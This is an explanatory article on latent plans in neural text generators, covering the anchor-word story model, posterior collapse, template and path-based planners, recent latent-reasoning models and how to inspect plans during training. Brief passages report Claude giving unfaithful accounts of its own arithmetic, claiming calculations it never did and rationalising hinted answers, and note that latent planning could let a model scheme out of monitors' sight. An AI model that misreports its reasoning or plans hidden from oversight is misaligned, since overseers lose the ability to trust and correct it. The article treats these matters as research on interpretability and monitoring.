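# Whether latent plans in neural text generators can be inspected and used as explanations

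## What a latent plan is and what it would have to explain

A neural text generator is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A latent plan is information about upcoming text that the generator forms before writing that text, and that does not appear in the finished text. Examples include a story outline that the model drafts but leaves out of the story, and a pattern of numbers inside the network that represents the last word of a line before the line begins. Some researchers study latent plans hoping to make models write better stories. Others want to know why a model wrote what it wrote, and for that purpose finding a plan is not enough, even if the plan makes sense to readers.

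### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one, either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and it never revises earlier tokens.

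The network turns the text into the probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called an activation and usually written $h_{\ell,i}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $i$. Most current language models are transformers, which have two main components: attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process it within a position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Attention in these models moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. So whatever the network computes at a line break, including any plan for the next line, stays available while it writes that line, even though it outputs one token at a time.

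Developers train the model on existing text, adjusting its weights to raise the probability it gives to each token that really came next. The training loss measures how far it still falls short. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": look up the probability the model gave to each actual next token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average. Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average is 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

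$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here the perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats perplexity and this kind of loss as equivalent in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, since each can be calculated from the other. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A standard way to follow progress is to compare the perplexity of successive checkpoints on text outside the training data.

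Perplexity is an average over tokens, and most tokens are fairly predictable from the few before them. A model that loses track of the murderer in a detective story may predict only a handful of tokens badly. The loss also contains no term for planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) takes up a suggestion by Bachmann and Nagarajan that training may even weaken the pressure to plan, because the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it would have written itself. For example, in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. A model that failed to look ahead and favoured "a" is penalised for that one token, and then the training text supplies "an" anyway.

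Yet models do produce rhymes, and programs whose opening lines set up what the closing lines use. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways a model might write a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, writing the second line without planning its ending and looking for a rhyme when it gets there. Or it could choose candidate end words before starting the line and write towards one of them. A reader usually can't tell from the couplet alone which happened, so researchers look inside the model or study models whose plan has a known location.

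### Built-in, written and emergent plans

A built-in plan has its own variable or module. *Narrative Text Generation with a Latent Discrete Plan* (Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2020) describes a story generator that takes a title, picks one word for each sentence to come, and then writes the story. For the title "the exam", it picked "midterm", "knew", "nervous", "performed" and "passed". Anyone inspecting such a model knows where to look, but may find nothing useful there. Training can end in posterior collapse, in which the generator writes text without using its latent variable, and the variable carries no information about the text.

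A written plan is an outline in ordinary words that the model produces before the text. A model asked for a novel might first write that Ana inherits a mill in chapter one and finds forged accounts in chapter two, and then write the chapters with this outline in its context. People can read the plan directly, but the chapters may not follow it. The usual measure of this is plan adherence, the share of plan items that the finished text carries out.

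An emergent plan is a latent plan that researchers find in the activations of a model that was not designed to have one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was completing a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, its activations represented "rabbit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, which ends in that word. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or their tools miss some of its plans.

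The most common tool for finding an emergent plan is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a later word, from the generator's activations. Information is decodable if a probe can recover it, whether or not the generator uses it. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far in advance, even though counting by twos doesn't require a plan.

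They therefore use "latent planning" more strictly than the wide definition of a latent plan, and require two effects. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that fits the word. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model would have written "is" in any case, so the sentence doesn't show backward planning, as writing "an" to fit a planned "accountant" does.

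### Four claims that come apart

People who offer a latent plan as an explanation tend to make four claims, often in one breath:

- A person can read the plan.
- Changes in the plan go with better text.
- The text depends on the plan.
- The plan explains the text.

Each needs its own evidence, as an invented example shows. A generator takes a title, forms a plan of five words and writes five sentences. For "The Lost Key", the plan is "key, rain, neighbour, attic, found". In the story, Marta loses her key, searches for it in the rain, gets help from a neighbour, looks in the attic and finds the key, which no longer fits the door.

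Suppose the engineers print the plans from ten checkpoints. Every plan consists of ordinary words, so anyone can read it. Over the ten checkpoints, the words shift from mostly nouns to mostly verbs, but a panel of readers rates the stories the same throughout, so this visible change in the plans has nothing to do with the quality of the stories.

Suppose the plans grow more specific during training, from "thing, went, thing" to "key, rain, neighbour", and the panel likes the later stories better. The engineers then replace "attic" with "garden" in the plan and run the generator again, but Marta still finds the key in the attic. The part of the network that writes sentences has been working from the title alone, and the plan and story agreed only because both came from that title. The part that forms plans and the part that writes sentences both improved because training continued.

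Replacing "attic" with "garden" is an intervention, which means changing a plan or an activation and observing how the text changes. The two curves alone can't show whether the plan affects the text, because training time alone can raise both.

Suppose instead that the key does move to the garden. The text then depends on the plan, at least for where the key is. Someone asks why the story ends badly, and an engineer points to "rain", reasoning that gloomy weather led to a gloomy ending. The engineers replace "rain" with "sunshine". The sun comes out in the second sentence, but the key still doesn't fit, because the bad ending came from the word "Lost" in the title. Moving the key had shown that the text depends on the plan, but the explanation was still wrong because it concerned the ending, which the plan did not control.

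A plan word can also affect the text in a way that has little to do with the meaning a reader gives it. In Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick's plan for "the exam", almost anyone would read "passed" as the exam result, but the story their model generated ends with the sentence "I passed out."

In real models too, being able to decode a plan doesn't show that the model uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the upcoming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced those activations, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme substantially.

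Evidence for one of the four claims does not establish the others. A text can depend on a plan that nobody can read, such as a vector of a thousand numbers. Depending completely on a plan can also make a text worse. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried a version that had to use every plan word, and its stories were slightly less coherent than those of a version with more freedom. Their version with a collapsed plan had a lower estimated perplexity than either. A good perplexity score is therefore no evidence that a model has a working plan, let alone that the plan explains anything.

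### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it, and faithful if it matches what produced the output. It can be plausible without being faithful, even for simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and got 95. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But in its activations they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit, with the two combining at the end. The explanation is plausible because the school method is correct arithmetic, but it is not faithful because the model computed the sum differently. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, where the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data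 but learns to do sums by a separate route.

The steps a model writes out sometimes match its internal computation. When Claude was given a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and Anthropic found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the model. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. The written steps can look like honest working in all three cases.

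Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when they biased models towards wrong answers, the models often wrote out reasoning that justified those answers. *What's the plan?* (2026) argues that the model must have been considering the suggested answer before it wrote the justification, which makes the justification a sign of planning. If that is right, a written outline or chain of reasoning may itself follow a plan that nobody has seen, so it needs testing as much as an emergent plan does.

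The plan's readability adds to the difficulty, because a reader can nearly always find a connection between five familiar words and the story below them, as the engineer did with "rain". Researchers disagree about how closely an explanation must match the model's computation to count as faithful, but on any account, finding such a connection easily is not evidence that the plan explains the story.

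### Uses for an explanation

The most ordinary use of a latent plan is debugging. If a character who died in chapter three turns up in chapter five, it helps to know whether the outline included her or the chapter departed from a sound outline, because the two errors need different repairs. The developer needs to know that the text depends on the outline for which characters appear, but doesn't need a full explanation of the prose.

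Controlling a story requires less of a plan than explaining it does. A writer who changes "attic" to "garden" in the plan wants the key to be in the garden. If the edit reliably puts it there, that is enough for the writer, whether or not the plan explains the rest of the story.

For oversight, people also need to be able to tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "monitorability" for how well they can do this from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). Commonly, one AI system checks another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If a model plans in its activations and doesn't write the plan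 down, the monitor has no reasoning to review. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to study latent planning, because it could let a model scheme without alerting anyone outside. They saw little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models they tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with model size.

A decodable signal that tends to accompany bad behaviour might be enough for a simple alarm, even if it causes nothing, as long as the two keep occurring together. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something harmful needs a faithful explanation, and one that is merely plausible could do damage by ending the inquiry too early.

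## Training a generator whose plan can be read

The most direct way to get a readable plan is to build the generator around one. The designer fixes the form of the plan in advance, such as one word per sentence, and the model must learn to fill it with something useful. Stories don't come with plans, so in 2019 Yao and colleagues used RAKE, a keyword extractor, to tag the most important word in each sentence of their training stories. Their model learned to predict the keywords from a title, and then to write the story from the title and keywords. Anyone could read those plans, but a fixed rule had chosen the words before training began, so training could not change the choice. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick's model does without the tags and learns which word of each sentence belongs in the plan while it learns to write the story.

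### The parts of the anchor-word model

The words of the plan are called anchor words, and there is one for each sentence. A part of the model called the prior produces them from the title $t$. It generates them in order, so each one depends on the title and on the anchor words before it:

$$p_\phi(z \mid t) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_\phi(z_i \mid z_{<i}, t)$$

Here $z_i$ is the anchor word for sentence $i$, and $K$ is the number of sentences. A decoder then generates the story $x$ from the title and the plan, with probability $p_\theta(x \mid t, z)$. The prior and the decoder share a three-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers.

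Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick tried two decoders. The free decoder receives the title and all the anchor words and writes from left to right, but it doesn't have to use any of the anchor words. The copying decoder starts each sentence from its anchor word, writing leftwards to the beginning and then rightwards to the end, which guarantees that every anchor word appears.

The training data are 78,529 short stories with titles, mostly five sentences long, and none of them has a plan. Computing a story's exact probability would mean summing over every possible plan, and a vocabulary of 37,905 words allows about $8 \times 10^{22}$ plans of five words. Training therefore also uses an inference network, which takes a finished sentence and outputs a probability distribution over its anchor word, $q_\gamma(z_i \mid x_i, t)$. Only plans sampled from this distribution need to be considered. When the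 model writes a new story, there are no finished sentences to infer from, so the plan comes from the prior instead.

### The price of a plan

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which gets its name because it can never exceed the true log probability of the story:

$$\log p(x \mid t) \;\ge\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\gamma(z \mid x,t)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z,t)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\gamma(z \mid x,t)\,\|\,p_\phi(z \mid t)\big)}_{\text{cost of the plan}}$$

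Training estimates the reconstruction term by drawing a plan from the inference network, giving it to the decoder, and taking the decoder's log probability for the real story. A plan that helps the decoder predict the story raises this term. The objective then subtracts a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the inference network's distribution over anchor words departs from the one the prior produces from the title alone. Without this penalty, the inference network, which takes the story as input, could pass the decoder information that the prior can't supply when the model writes something new.

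Take the sentence "Jill won the race". Suppose the inference network gives "won" and "race" a probability of 0.5 each, while the prior gives them 0.25 and 0.125 and spreads the rest over other words. The cost is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.25} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.125} \approx 0.35 + 0.69 = 1.04$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The plan pays for itself only if it improves the log probability of the sentence by more than that. Say the decoder gives the sentence a log probability of −20 with no plan, −19 with the anchor word "race" and −18 with "won". The average with a plan is −18.5, a gain of 1.5, which covers the cost and leaves 0.46. Had the gain been only 1, the model would have scored better without planning.

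With these numbers, the inference network does best by putting about 84% of the probability on "won" and 16% on "race", rather than splitting it evenly, because "won" helps the decoder more and is more probable under the prior. A learned anchor word is therefore a compromise between being informative about the sentence and being predictable from the title. The most important word in the sentence may be too hard to predict from the title.

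Finding the best division is awkward because the choice of a word is discrete. Training normally works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the score, but there is nothing halfway between "won" and "race" to try, so that calculation can't pass through the sampled word. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick used REINFORCE, a method from 1992, for this step. It draws a plan, checks how well the decoder predicts the story from it, and makes that plan more probable if the result beat a baseline:

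$$\nabla_\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{q_\gamma}[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\gamma}\big[(R(z) - b)\,\nabla_\gamma \log q_\gamma(z \mid x,t)\big]$$

$R(z)$ is the log probability of the story given the plan, and the baseline $b$ is a moving average of recent results. When $b = -18.5$, drawing "won" scores +0.5 and drawing "race" scores −0.5, so "won" becomes more likely.

Estimates of this kind are noisy. Besides using the baseline, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick added a term that rewards the inference network for spreading probability over several words, and they trained the model in stages. They first trained the inference network with a decoder that only had to reconstruct single sentences. Then they froze the inference network and trained the prior and the story decoder. Finally, they trained everything together.

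### How the plan collapsed, and what prevented it

The ELBO does not require the model to use its plan, so training can end in posterior collapse. If the inference network outputs the same word for every sentence, the prior soon learns to predict that word with certainty, and the KL term falls to zero. The plan then gives the decoder no information about the sentence, but a capable decoder does almost as well without it.

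When the inference network could choose anchor words from the whole vocabulary, the model used the same plan whatever the title. The plan was "forms forms forms forms" for both "the new bed" and "race". The word has nothing to do with beds or races, and any other constant would have worked as well. The stories never used the anchor words, and the model's perplexity was almost exactly that of a model with no plan.

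The remedy was to restrict the inference network to words that occur in the sentence it is looking at:

$$q_\gamma(z_i = v \mid x_i, t) = 0 \quad \text{if } v \notin x_i$$

Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick also barred stopwords such as "the", which occur almost everywhere. The inference network can no longer output "forms" for a sentence about a mattress. Its choice has to change with the sentence, and the prior can't always predict that choice because it receives only the title. The model therefore can't avoid a penalty by always choosing the same word. Every anchor word given to the decoder in training also occurs in the matching sentence, so training pushes the decoder towards using the plan, though the free decoder may still ignore it.

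Restricting the choice of anchor to the 5 to 20 words of a sentence also made training steadier, because each anchor word's penalty could be computed exactly instead of sampled. Training also used free bits, a safeguard that stops rewarding the model for lowering the penalty once it is below a set threshold. The restriction therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, though the contrast between the versions suggests that it explains most of it.

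### Results of the anchor-word model

The comparison included a model with no plan and one with keyword-supervised plans in the style of Yao and colleagues. "Anchor words used" is the share of anchor words that appear in their matching sentences. Plan diversity uses entropy to measure how varied the plans are.

| Model | Perplexity | Anchor words used | Plan diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 17.3 | – | – |
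| Keyword-supervised plan | ≤ 28.3 | 39% | 8.71 |
| Latent plan, free decoder | ≤ 21.3 | 73% | 9.24 |
| Latent plan, copying decoder | ≤ 20.9 | 100% | 9.24 |
| Latent plan, unrestricted inference network | ≤ 17.5 | 0% | 0.01 |

The model with no plan has the lowest perplexity, but part of its lead comes from how perplexity was measured. Its perplexity can be computed exactly. For the planning models, Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick could only estimate an upper bound from 20 sampled plans, and the true values may be lower. The bound for the keyword-supervised model is the least reliable because that model had no inference network. They fitted one afterwards, and a poor fit would inflate the figure. Taken at face value, the bound for the latent plan with the free decoder is about 15 nats per story worse than the score without a plan, or roughly three per sentence. In the terms of the toy example,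 the plan adds more nats than it removes. The order was the same on a second collection of stories without titles, though the gaps were smaller. Perplexity there was 40.0 with no plan, at most 40.8 with the latent plan and at most 42.2 with keywords.

Human readers, by contrast, slightly preferred the latent plan to no plan. For 200 titles, three raters each compared a story from the latent-plan model (with the free decoder) with one from a rival. The only statistically significant difference between the models was in coherence, where raters preferred the latent plan to no plan in 36% of judgements and the reverse in 29%, with the rest tied. The latent plan was about level with the keyword-supervised plan on coherence, at 31% to 32%. On how well the story fitted its title, it led no plan by 33% to 30% and the keyword-supervised plan by 39% to 34%. Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick suggest that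 the better fit to titles comes from the ELBO, which favours anchor words that the title makes predictable. Raters judged stories written by people more coherent than the model's in 80% of comparisons.

The clearest gain is in the share of anchor words used, 73% against 39% for the keywords. This share depends on how randomly the model samples its words. It rose to 80% with cautious settings and fell to 59% with the most varied, while the share for the keyword-supervised plan went from 43% to 29%. Because the measure counts words and not meanings, it can understate or overstate the plan's influence. One sentence with the anchor word "dismay" never used it, but had a character realise that she "wasn't able to attempt it", which is close in meaning. The word "race" is likely to turn up in a story called "race" with or without a plan, and the percentage includes such matches.

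A planned word may mislead a reader of the plan even when the story uses it, as "passed" did for "the exam". For the title "race", the plan was "participate, high, challenged, sure, won", but in the story "high" appeared in "high school" and "sure" in a sentence about Jill not being sure.

The learned plans also differ from keywords in their mix of parts of speech. The inference network chose 42% nouns, 39% verbs and 11% adjectives, while RAKE's keywords were 58% nouns, 33% verbs and 6% adjectives. A learned plan therefore gives the reader somewhat more information about what happens and less about the people and things involved.

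### Templates and paths

Anchor words are easy to read because, unlike most latent variables, they had meanings before training began. In *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) sort latent variables by how a person can interpret them. A discrete variable divides texts into clusters, a continuous one compresses a text into a list of numbers, and a structured one assigns interdependent labels to the parts of a text. After training, someone still has to work out what cluster 17 or the third number stands for. This is also true of planners that predict a cluster for the next sentence.

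Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018) used structured labels in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation*. Their generator turns database records into short descriptions of, for example, restaurants. It writes in segments of up to four words, and each segment has a numbered hidden state. In a text that begins "The Golden Palace is a coffee shop providing Indian food", the segments have the states 55, 59, 12, 3, 50 and 1. The sequence of states is a template, a plan of which facts to mention and in what order.

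This design doesn't use an inference network, a lower bound or REINFORCE. In its simpler version, the words of a segment depend only on the database and that segment's own state, so the calculation can reuse partial sums to add up the probabilities of every possible way of dividing a text into segments and labelling them. Training then maximises the exact probability of the text. The wording of one segment can't depend on the wording of another in this version, but a second version lets each word depend on all the words before it and keeps the sum exact.

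After training, Wiseman and colleagues found the most probable labelling of each training text and collected the 100 most common templates. They could then make the model follow any of these templates when describing a new database record. For a restaurant called the Travellers Rest Beefeater, one template produced a single sentence giving its star rating and location, and another added a second sentence. A user who doesn't want customer ratings mentioned can pick a template without them, which is hard to do with a generator that has no explicit plan.

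To find out what the states mean, the researchers took each state that mostly produced words from the database and measured the share that came from its most common field, such as price or area. This share, which they call purity, averaged 82% on the restaurant data but only 37.5% on Wikipedia biographies, where 135 states had to cover about 1,700 kinds of field. Even on the restaurant data, a reader can mislabel a state. State 50 produced "Indian" in the Golden Palace text, so it looks like the slot for cuisine. But for the Beefeater, whose record lists no cuisine, the same state produced "riverside", and the generator wrote that the restaurant was "providing riverside food".

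The templates lower quality somewhat. On the restaurant test data, the better version scored 59.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, while a conventional neural generator scored 65.9. The templates also suit only a narrow kind of text. The states are readable because readers can check them against a database, which a story doesn't have.

A continuous plan is harder still to read. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modeling via Stochastic Processes*, represented each sentence as a point, given by 8, 16 or 32 numbers, and a document as a path through those points. They modelled the path as a Brownian bridge, a random walk pinned at both ends. If it runs from $z_0$ to $z_T$, the point at step $t$ follows a normal distribution:

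$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\left(1-\tfrac{t}{T}\right) z_0 + \tfrac{t}{T}\, z_T,\; \tfrac{t(T-t)}{T}\right)$$

With ten steps, the expected point at step 1 is one-tenth of the way from the start to the end, with a variance of 0.9. At step 5, the expected point is the midpoint and the variance is 2.5, so the plan is least constrained in the middle. The encoder learned to place a sentence near the line between an earlier and a later sentence of the same document, and to keep sentences from other documents away from that line. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write each sentence from the preceding text and that sentence's point. To generate a document, the system samples a start and an end, samples a path between them and writes text that follows the path.

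A person can read from such a path only how far along the text is. In conversations about restaurants, a simple classifier given the points for two sentences five apart could tell which came first 79% of the time, compared with 67% using GPT-2's activations and 50% by guessing. A person cannot tell from the path what a given sentence will be about, because none of the numbers stands for a topic or an event.

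The generator turned out to hardly need the path. In a code review after publication, Wang and colleagues found that their original program had not used the goal-directed path when generating text. They published a corrected version, which compares real paths with a static plan that repeats the starting point. They made the models write past the natural end of a restaurant conversation and measured how far the lengths of the speakers' turns strayed from normal. With 32 numbers per point, the error was 33% with the real path and 9% with the static one, compared with 82% for GPT-2 without a plan. No method was consistently better at keeping the sections of a text in the right order.

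The representations helped, and the researchers guess that this is because training with them made the decoder more stable. The movement along the path, which is the part that looks most like a plan, did not improve results on these measures and sometimes made them worse.

### Latent variables in language models since 2025

These systems, now dated, were small and handled narrow tasks. By 2018, Kim and colleagues were warning that plain language models predict sentences so well that a developer needs a very good reason to add latent variables. Several groups have recently proposed such reasons, and their models differ a good deal in how much of the plan a person can see.

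*The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) starts from the example of a model that writes film reviews. An ordinary transformer does not fix in advance whether a review will be positive. It infers this from the words it has already generated, so a few stray words can push the review in the wrong direction. Fleuret's model can set such properties through a random code, one of 65,536, which its middle layer receives at every token. During training, an encoder that sees the whole text picks codes that suit it, much as the inference network picks anchor words, and a KL penalty with a free allowance per token limits how much information the codes can carry. Fleuret trained versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and reports substantial improvements on downstream tasks.

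A toy experiment shows what information the codes carry. Each training text was a row of 64 underscores with one letter repeated eight times somewhere in it, plus scattered exclamation marks as noise. Fleuret generated several texts from the same codes and compared them. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, or about one bit per text, the codes made no visible difference. At 1/8 of a bit per token, or about eight bits per text, they fixed the position of the letters. This is consistent with the roughly 5.8 bits needed to choose one of 57 possible positions. With a larger allowance the codes also fixed the noise, and with a larger one still they carried the entire text, after which the model could no longer generate correctly from random codes.

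A latent variable can therefore carry too much information as well as too little. The only way to interpret its codes is to compare texts that share them. This works for a row of underscores, where there are few things to look for, but the codes of an 8-billion-parameter model have no names, so the person comparing its texts has to guess what to compare.

*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose plan is closer to ordinary meaning. The plan is a sentence embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents what a passage says without its exact wording. After reading the prompt, the model turns random noise into an embedding over about 50 small steps, a process called diffusion. It then writes a continuation guided by that embedding. In a test on the endings of four-sentence stories, judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model beat the larger GPT-2 XL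 more than 70% of the time on coherence and commonsense reasoning.

People can't interpret a plan made of 768 numbers directly, so Lovelace and colleagues looked at which words the plan makes more likely. They took the opening "I went to the carnival and", supplied the embedding of a particular continuation, and compared each word's log probability with its value when the embedding was pure noise. For a continuation about winning a pet fish, the largest increases were for words such as "ring toss", "gold fish" and the fish's name, "Flash". This is a sensible way to read a continuous plan, but the embeddings came from finished continuations. The experiment therefore shows what the decoder can extract from a good plan, not what the model's own plans contain before it writes. The researchers can also use a small classifier to steer a plan's sentiment or toxicity as it forms, but this doesn't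 make the rest of the plan readable.

Another approach is to train the read-out together with the plan. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a planner works through a maths problem as a series of vectors, and a separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. The decoder sees neither the question nor the text it has already decoded, so whatever it writes about the problem must come from the vector. The text never goes back into the planner, so an inspector can read the steps without changing them.

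The same vector can be decoded into many different texts, which makes the plan hard to read. For a given question, the planner always produces the same vectors, and all the variation comes from sampling the decoder. On a set of school maths problems, a version with about a billion parameters got 36% right with one sample. With 128 samples, at least one was right for 81% of the problems. For many problems, then, the same series of vectors decodes into both wrong and right solutions, so no single decoded text can be treated as the plan. The same language model trained to write out its reasoning in words got 50% with one sample and 93% with 128, so here the latent plan is both less accurate and harder to read.

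*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the most legible of the recent latents. Before choosing a token, the model feeds its own activations back into itself for a set number of steps. Training requires the activation at each step to predict the token that many places ahead, so the model's ordinary output layer can convert each of these latents into probabilities over tokens. On small Sudoku puzzles, the first latent's probabilities sharpened towards the correct digit as the model looked further ahead. Some latents remained split between digits, which an inspector can read as uncertainty.

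This look-ahead raised a two-layer model's accuracy on full Sudoku from 12.5% to 35.5%. Results were mixed with existing language models of up to a billion parameters, which seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead. The latents are also limited to predictions of particular upcoming tokens. That is ideal for a grid of digits, but a plan for a novel would need to reach much further ahead and not be tied to exact words.

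*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) returns to discrete codes. It compresses written reasoning into a sequence of special tokens, trains a language model to produce those tokens before its answer, and adds an auxiliary decoder to translate them into readable steps. The decoder trains on a separate branch, which keeps it from interfering with the model's performance. However, the model doesn't use the translation to produce its answer, so a fluent translation shows only that the information can be decoded from the tokens.

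All these methods need training, and some need it from scratch. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) objects that an existing model already produces text according to some strategy, and that retraining it from scratch to expose that strategy would be "inefficient, if not impossible". The retrained model might also follow a different strategy, in which case its readable plan would explain only its own text.

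## Reading the plan during training

Collapse starts early in training, so an inspector who reads a generator's plans at intervals can catch it while restarting the run would waste little compute. Someone who read the collapsed anchor-word model's plans only after training would find "forms forms forms forms" under every title.

### A reading procedure

The steps below suit a model like the anchor-word one, with a prior, an inference network and a decoder.

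1. Before training, set aside a few hundred titles and a few hundred finished stories that the model won't train on. Fix the random seeds and the sampling settings too, because cautious sampling raises plan adherence by itself.
2. Save checkpoints, close together at first and further apart later. The open language model Pythia-1.4B is a good pattern. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes its 154 released checkpoints, all from one run: the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step.
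3. At each checkpoint, sample ten plans per title from the prior, write a story from each, and keep everything.
4. Compute the diversity of the plans and the stories' adherence to them.
5. Run the inference network on the finished stories. Record the KL term and the mutual information between plan and text, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Only the sampled plans show what the model is planning, but readers tend to see more meaning in them than is there. Diversity, measured by entropy, is harder to over-interpret. If it falls towards zero, the plans have collapsed. High diversity is less informative, because an untrained prior picks words almost at random and may produce the most varied plans of the run. It helps to compute entropy both over all the plans together and within each title. If the plans for "race" vary as much with one another as plans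 for different titles do, the plans contain no information about the title.

A KL term near zero is a common sign of collapse, but a large one doesn't show that the plan is informative. For a prior that doesn't depend on a title, the average KL term splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]}_{\text{average KL term}} = \underbrace{I_q(x;z)}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

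Here $q(z)$ is the inference network's distribution averaged over all texts. Suppose the prior gives "won" and "lost" a probability of 0.5 each. If one inference network picks "won" for every story, its KL term is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, all of it mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior. If another picks "won" for the half of the stories that end well and "lost" for the rest, its KL term is also 0.69 nats, but all of it is mutual information. Free bits, the safeguard in the anchor-word model, can make the KL term even harder to interpret by holding it near a threshold that the developer chose.

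Mutual information is therefore the better number to watch, though it is hard to estimate. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) subtracts an estimate of the mismatch from the KL term, but warns that the result estimates an upper bound. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (Menon, Blei and Vondrick, 2022) offers a lower bound, using a classifier to match each text in a batch with the latent inferred from it. If the classifier does better than chance, the latents contain information about the texts. With a batch of 32, this lower bound cannot exceed ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. Recording both estimates gives a rough range for the true value.

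Both describe the inference network. A decoder may fail to use even perfectly informative plans, so the matching test is worth repeating on stories that the decoder generated from sampled plans. The stories in a batch should have the same title or very similar ones, because otherwise the title alone could be enough to match a plan to its story.

A simple check of plan adherence is to score each story against both its own plan and a different plan for the same title. Only the difference between the two scores suggests that the story follows its own plan.

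### How a plan collapses

He and colleagues explain collapse by the order in which the parts of the model learn. They studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), models with an inference network, a decoder and an ELBO objective like the anchor-word model's. Given a decoder and a prior, Bayes' rule determines how probable each latent is for a given text. This distribution is the model's true posterior, and the inference network tries to approximate it. The ELBO can be written to show how well it succeeds:

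$$\text{ELBO} = \log p_\theta(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\gamma(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes any gap between the inference network and the true posterior. The true posterior changes whenever the decoder changes, so the inference network has to keep adjusting to match it.

Take the two words "won" and "lost" again. At the start of training neither has anything to do with the story. Then the decoder begins to associate "won" with victories, and for one such story the true posterior moves to 90% "won". The inference network hasn't caught up and still gives each word 50%. The penalty is

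$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

nats. Training can remove it by teaching the inference network to recognise victories, or by making the decoder treat the two words alike again. If the decoder has so far gained less than 0.51 nats from the distinction, dropping it improves the objective at once. He and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training tends to go this way. Once the decoder predicts text well without the latent, small changes to the weights no longer help, even if a better model that uses the latent exists.

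They observed this on artificial sequences, using a latent of one number. They plotted 500 texts as points, with the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the inference network's mean on the vertical axis. All the points started at the origin. Under ordinary training, the points spread out horizontally as the decoder began to use the latent, but they barely moved vertically and eventually returned to the origin.

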